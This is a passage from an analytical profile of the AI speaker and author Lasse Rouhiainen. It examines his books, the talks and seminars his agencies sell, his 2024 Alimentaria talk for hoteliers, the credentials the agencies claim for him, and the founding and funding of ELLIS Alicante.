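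The title of Rouhiainen's 2026 book means "Master artificial intelligence before it masters you". In Planeta's synopsis, the danger is that readers without the right skills will lose out to people who have them, although the title sounds like a warning about losing control of AI. Planeta's remedy is for readers to turn the book's strategies into a "competitive advantage".

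## Speaking, consulting and ELLIS Alicante

Rouhiainen also sells keynote talks, workshops and company training on ChatGPT and other generative AI. Five booking agencies offer him, mainly to managers without technical training. Only two of them, A-Speakers and Thinking Heads, have their own biographies of him. Performing Artistes and F4 Group print the same text, and The Closer has a shorter rewording of it.

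### What a company can book

F4 Group describes three seminars, which are the most practical part of the offer. The first presents five generative AI tools that a company can use immediately and the difficulties it may face. The second covers only ChatGPT. The third covers tools for finding information, making images and videos, and creating video avatars (computer-generated presenters).

These descriptions are probably a few years old. One lists image creation and data analysis among the advanced features of ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot. OpenAI opened both to free users during 2024, so the text was most likely written before then. Rouhiainen has presumably updated the seminars since, as he did his book on ChatGPT.

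A-Speakers offers four keynotes by Rouhiainen, on AI strategy, generative AI as a competitive advantage, how different industries use AI, and careers. Thinking Heads offers three, on the future of work, the digital transformation of companies, and the effects of technology on society. The talk on society is the only one on any of the lists whose description mentions ethical problems, although Rouhiainen discussed them for several minutes in his 2020 podcast interview.

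A keynote is too short to fulfil some of the promises. According to A-Speakers, the strategy keynote leaves a company with "a concrete AI roadmap". Thinking Heads says a keynote normally lasts 45 to 60 minutes, which is enough time to explain what AI does well and show examples from similar firms. A plan for one company also depends on what its staff do all day, what data it holds and how serious a mistake would be, and somebody has to find these things out before or after the talk. A workshop with the company's employees suits this better, because they can try a tool on their own tasks and see where it fails.

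Consulting is the least documented part of Rouhiainen's work. A-Speakers calls him an AI consultant who helps organisations move from experiments to "structured implementation", but gives no example of a project with its client, duration and result.

Thinking Heads lists English and Spanish as his working languages. The only published price, from The Closer, is €5,000 to €10,000. The Closer does not specify whether this is for a talk, a workshop or a full day of training. It is an asking price, and clients may pay less.

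Even so, the range suggests that Rouhiainen earns more from talks than from books. If he receives a royalty of about 10 per cent on the 2018 book, a common rate for paperbacks, he would have to sell around 3,300 copies at €14.95 to earn €5,000. One talk at the bottom of the range brings in the same amount before the agency's commission. This may be why the agencies give the books so much space, since a book with modest sales can still pay for itself if it persuades a few companies to hire its author.

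### Twenty minutes for hoteliers

A-Speakers says his experience is particularly strong in hotels and hospitality, where he advises on operations, customer experience and internal efficiency. This is one of the more credible claims in the biographies because it fits evidence from long before the agency wrote it. He worked mostly with tourism businesses in 2009 and was still teaching hotels about video around 2021.

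It also fits his best-documented talk, which he was due to give at Alimentaria, a food, drink and catering trade fair in Barcelona. The programme entry, Alimentaria's *Lasse Rouhianen*, misspells his surname and lists the talk for 19 March 2024, from 14:00 to 14:20, on the second talks stage of the Horeca Hub in Hall 6. ("Horeca" is trade shorthand for hotels, restaurants and catering.) The talk's title began with an allusion to Steven Spielberg's film *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* and continued with "7 things a hotelier should know today about our future".

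The second half of the talk's title repeats the subtitle of his 2018 book, but changes the number from 101 to seven and addresses hoteliers. Seven points in 20 minutes left less than three minutes for each, which is enough to name a use of AI and give an example, but hardly enough to compare products or discuss what could go wrong. The talk therefore had much the same limits as the short items in his books.

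What he planned to tell the hoteliers is unclear. The summary lists sustainability and digitalisation as the two large trends but does not mention AI. It also includes a question about increasingly digital and sustainable guests, "Do we hoteliers know what they want?" This is an odd question from a speaker who is not a hotelier, so somebody from the hotel trade may have written it, perhaps to introduce several talks at once.

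The Alimentaria talk is his latest with a known date. That is weak evidence that he has been less active since, because companies rarely publish programmes for in-house training. A-Speakers must have written or revised its biography after July 2024, since it mentions his ChatGPT book. None of the five agencies mentions the book he published in January 2026. F4 Group says he has spoken in Colombia, Honduras and Guatemala, but gives no dates or events.

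### Checking the credentials

The agencies differ in what they claim for him, and the most impressive claims appear in only one biography.

| Claim | A-Speakers | F4 Group and Performing Artistes | The Closer | Thinking Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | More than 15 | 18 | 18 | "Various" |
| Press | Featured in Harvard Business Review | Wrote for Harvard Business Review, the BBC and Business Insider | Featured in the same three | Cited by international media, none named |
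| Named clients | Microsoft, Workday, Bayer | None | None | None |
| ELLIS Alicante | Co-founder | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The figures given for the number of countries where Rouhiainen has spoken are consistent: 18, more than 15 and, according to Planeta in 2018, more than 16. The agency F4 Group names nine: the United States, England, Spain, Finland, Estonia, Lithuania, Colombia, Honduras and Guatemala. Rouhiainen added Bahrain in his Media Shower interview, which brings the named countries to at least ten. A total of 18 is plausible for somebody who has taught in two languages since 2007.

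The topics of his talks are less certain. A-Speakers says he has given keynotes and training on AI in more than 15 countries. But Planeta's higher figure dates from the year of his first AI book, so he must have visited many of those countries as a marketing trainer. F4 Group introduces its list of nine countries with a sentence about digital and social media marketing. He may have spoken about AI in 15 countries since then, but the older count is not evidence that he did.

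**Press.** F4 Group says Rouhiainen has "written for" Harvard Business Review, the BBC and Business Insider, while The Closer says he has been "featured in" them, which may mean only that a journalist quoted him. Both descriptions are accurate for Harvard Business Review, which published his article on university teaching. Neither source gives a title or date for the BBC or Business Insider, so it is unclear whether he wrote for them, spoke to them or was only mentioned. The Closer's wording may not be a correction, since whoever shortened F4 Group's text may have changed the phrase without checking either version.

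The agency A-Speakers says that Rouhiainen has worked as a keynote speaker and trainer with Microsoft, the personnel and finance software company Workday, and the pharmaceutical company Bayer. It gives no dates, countries or events, so the work could have been anything from a training programme for hundreds of employees to one talk at a national office or a sponsored event. The claim rests on the agency's account alone.

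The agency's customer reviews are a little more informative. Darren Trofimczuk, an education technology specialist at the British training company QA Ltd, praises his seminars and workshops as clear and immediately useful. Two unsigned reviews describe a keynote on generative AI for a firm's private clients and two training sessions for a network of partners, who learned ways to use ChatGPT in their work. The reviews are evidence that he does the kinds of work the agencies advertise and that some customers were pleased, but they don't show whether anyone was still using the methods a few months later. His "Top rated!" label and score of 5.00 out of 5 are based on these three reviews.

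### How ELLIS Alicante began

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of AI research centres founded in 2018. Most of its units belong to universities or existing institutes, but the one in Alicante is an independent non-profit foundation that studies what it calls human-centric AI. According to ELLIS Alicante, its research covers models of human behaviour, systems that interact with people, and problems of trust such as fairness and privacy.

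ELLIS Alicante was created on 25 May 2020, according to its founding announcement (ELLIS Alicante, 2020). Ximo Puig, the president of the Valencian regional government, and Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist from Alicante, presented the centre by videoconference. Forty founders each gave €1,000, and the regional government committed €1.5 million a year. The centre described itself as the first ELLIS centre in southern Europe.

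The founders' €40,000 was less than 3 per cent of what the government promised for a single year. The money gave the foundation its starting capital and showed that it had support from people outside government, but could not have paid for a research group. ELLIS Alicante's audited accounts, *Cuentas anuales 2025*, put the endowment at €42,000. The extra €2,000 might come from two later contributors, although the foundation still refers to 40 founders.

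Public funding has been much less than planned. The foundation's income from its own activities, from all sources, was about €784,000 in 2024 and €771,000 in 2025, so the regional government cannot have contributed €1.5 million to either total. The regional grant for 2025 was apparently €380,000. ELLIS Alicante's *Transparency Portal* gives the amount as "380.00 euros", but this must be an error, because the accounts show €380,000 of the regional grant still unpaid at the end of the year. The portal also lists Intel, the European Commission and the Banco Sabadell Foundation among the funders.

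### What "co-founder" would mean

The claim that Rouhiainen is a co-founder comes from his publisher and A-Speakers, which both sell his work. Neither the founding announcement nor ELLIS Alicante's *Governance* page names the 40 founders, so they neither confirm nor refute it. It is still plausible. The foundation describes the founders as members of Spanish civil society, not as scientists, and €1,000 is an amount a self-employed speaker could afford. Rouhiainen had lived in or near Alicante for more than a decade by 2020, had published a well-known Spanish book on AI, and had been interested in human-centred AI before the foundation existed.

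If the claim is true, he was most likely one of 40 people who put up the initial capital. That would not give him a say in the research. ELLIS Alicante excludes founders from its board to keep it independent. The board governs the foundation and manages its assets, a director carries out the foundation's plans, and a separate board of scientists advises on the research.

Oliver is also a co-founder of ELLIS Alicante, and its annual report, *Memoria de actividad 2025*, names her as both co-founder and director. She promoted the project from the start and does research at the foundation. In 2025 the foundation had 11 doctoral students and four postdoctoral researchers, and produced 29 scientific publications. Four students completed their doctorates. One team won an international competition for systems that generate critical questions about an argument to encourage critical thinking. The report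 does not list Rouhiainen among the board members, scientific advisers or researchers.

A-Speakers says his co-founder status reflects his "close connection" to European AI research. A contribution of €1,000 would show that he supported such research, but not that he took part in it or that the scientists reviewed his own work. The distinction matters little to a company hiring him to explain ChatGPT, since that job requires clear teaching and up-to-date knowledge of the tools. It matters more if the company wants an expert opinion on whether an algorithm is biased or a system is safe, because researchers at the foundation study such questions and Rouhiainen has no known research record.

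Rouhiainen may have done more than give money. At the launch, Oliver said that two working groups had formed to continue the collaboration, one to attract private funding and the other to make the foundation better known. Rouhiainen had spent a decade teaching businesses how to get attention online, so the second group would have suited him, but it is not known whether he joined it.
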